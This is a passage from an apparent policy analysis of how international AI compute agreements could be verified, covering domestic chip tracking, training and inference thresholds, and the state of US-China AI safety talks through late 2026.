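The proposals contain less about where domestic chips come from. Six of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include some tracking of chip production, but only three include factory inspections. Without inspections, the Verifier would depend on the manufacturer's own figures. Two of the eight, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* and *Keep the Future Human*, include no method for finding hidden chips.

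MIRI's draft treaty acknowledges that it may be hard to be confident that a country isn't running a secret project on undeclared chips. Bringing the chips together helps, but may not be enough if a government deliberately undermines the effort in its own country.

### Very large training runs, smaller jobs and inference

A ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP would be the easiest of these limits to verify. A hidden site of 10,000 H100e would need eight years to reach that size, and the model would be badly out of date by then. To finish sooner, a cheater would need closer to 100,000 H100e, which is hard to hide in one place. The biggest risk would be a group of smaller sites jointly training one model using a low-communication method such as DiLoCo.

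If the limit were 10²⁵ FLOP, a site that satellites could probably detect would reach it in a month, so inspectors might find the site too late. MIRI's draft sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach in about a month. That is around 1,800 average Ascend chips, or less than 0.2 percent of those made by the end of 2025, so the Verifier would need an almost perfect count of domestic chips to verify compliance with the lower limit.

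MIRI's draft treaty sets a low threshold for reporting clusters because even a small cluster could soon do 10²² FLOP, the level at which the treaty would start monitoring training. Sixteen H100s could do it in 18 days, though they would take about five years to do 10²⁴ FLOP.

Rules on inference are even harder to verify, because a small site can do a lot of it. Generating one token takes about two operations for each of the model's parameters. At 10 percent of full speed, 100 H100e could generate about 50,000 tokens a second with a model of 100 billion parameters. At 50 tokens a second per copy, a data center the size of a shipping container could run 1,000 copies of the model at once.

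*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data center and monitoring that site closely. This could work for a secret model whose weights never left its H200s. It would fail if the company copied the weights to an unmonitored cluster of Ascends, and it couldn't control an open-weight model.

Baker and colleagues think that built-in features and network taps might eventually be able to verify compliance with rules on small inference jobs. Power sensors probably couldn't, because a small job's power use could fall within their margin of error, and whistleblower programs would be less effective because few people would be involved. The choice of rule therefore affects how soon domestic chips need close monitoring. A limit on the largest training runs could begin with inspections of large sites and a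 rough count of chips. A rule on inference would require close monitoring of domestic chips from the start, because Chinese companies already use them for much of their inference.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that governments would have to keep lowering any limit as algorithms improved, while better chips would let the same computation fit into a smaller building.

### Talks between the US and China

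The US and Chinese governments have started to discuss AI safety, but their public statements up to early December 2026 don't mention counting chips or inspecting data centers. Before their September summit, the US wanted to discuss working together to monitor cyberattacks directed by AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). At the summit, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported. The Trump administration calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using its preferred name for AI.

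In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This part of the talks is the closest to verification, since the two countries would need tests they both accepted before they could check whether a declared model followed a safety rule. But sharing test methods doesn't give either country access to the other's models or chips. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) also noted that official statements didn't explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

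Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for more coordination on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). On the same day, Trump told a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that the US opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). An agreement between the two countries might still be possible, but Trump's position is a poor sign for an agreement that would also need Malaysia and other hosts of large data centers.

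The most concrete result was Trump and Xi's shared position, as described by Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Monitoring data center chips would do little to verify this, because a weapon can run its own AI on a small processor. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts that detailed checks on AI in weapons would face severe political obstacles.

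Bessent also said China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build up its own chip industry. If that continues, Chinese factories will make a growing share of the chips an agreement would have to cover. Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the main unresolved issues are import duties and the future of their tariff truce.
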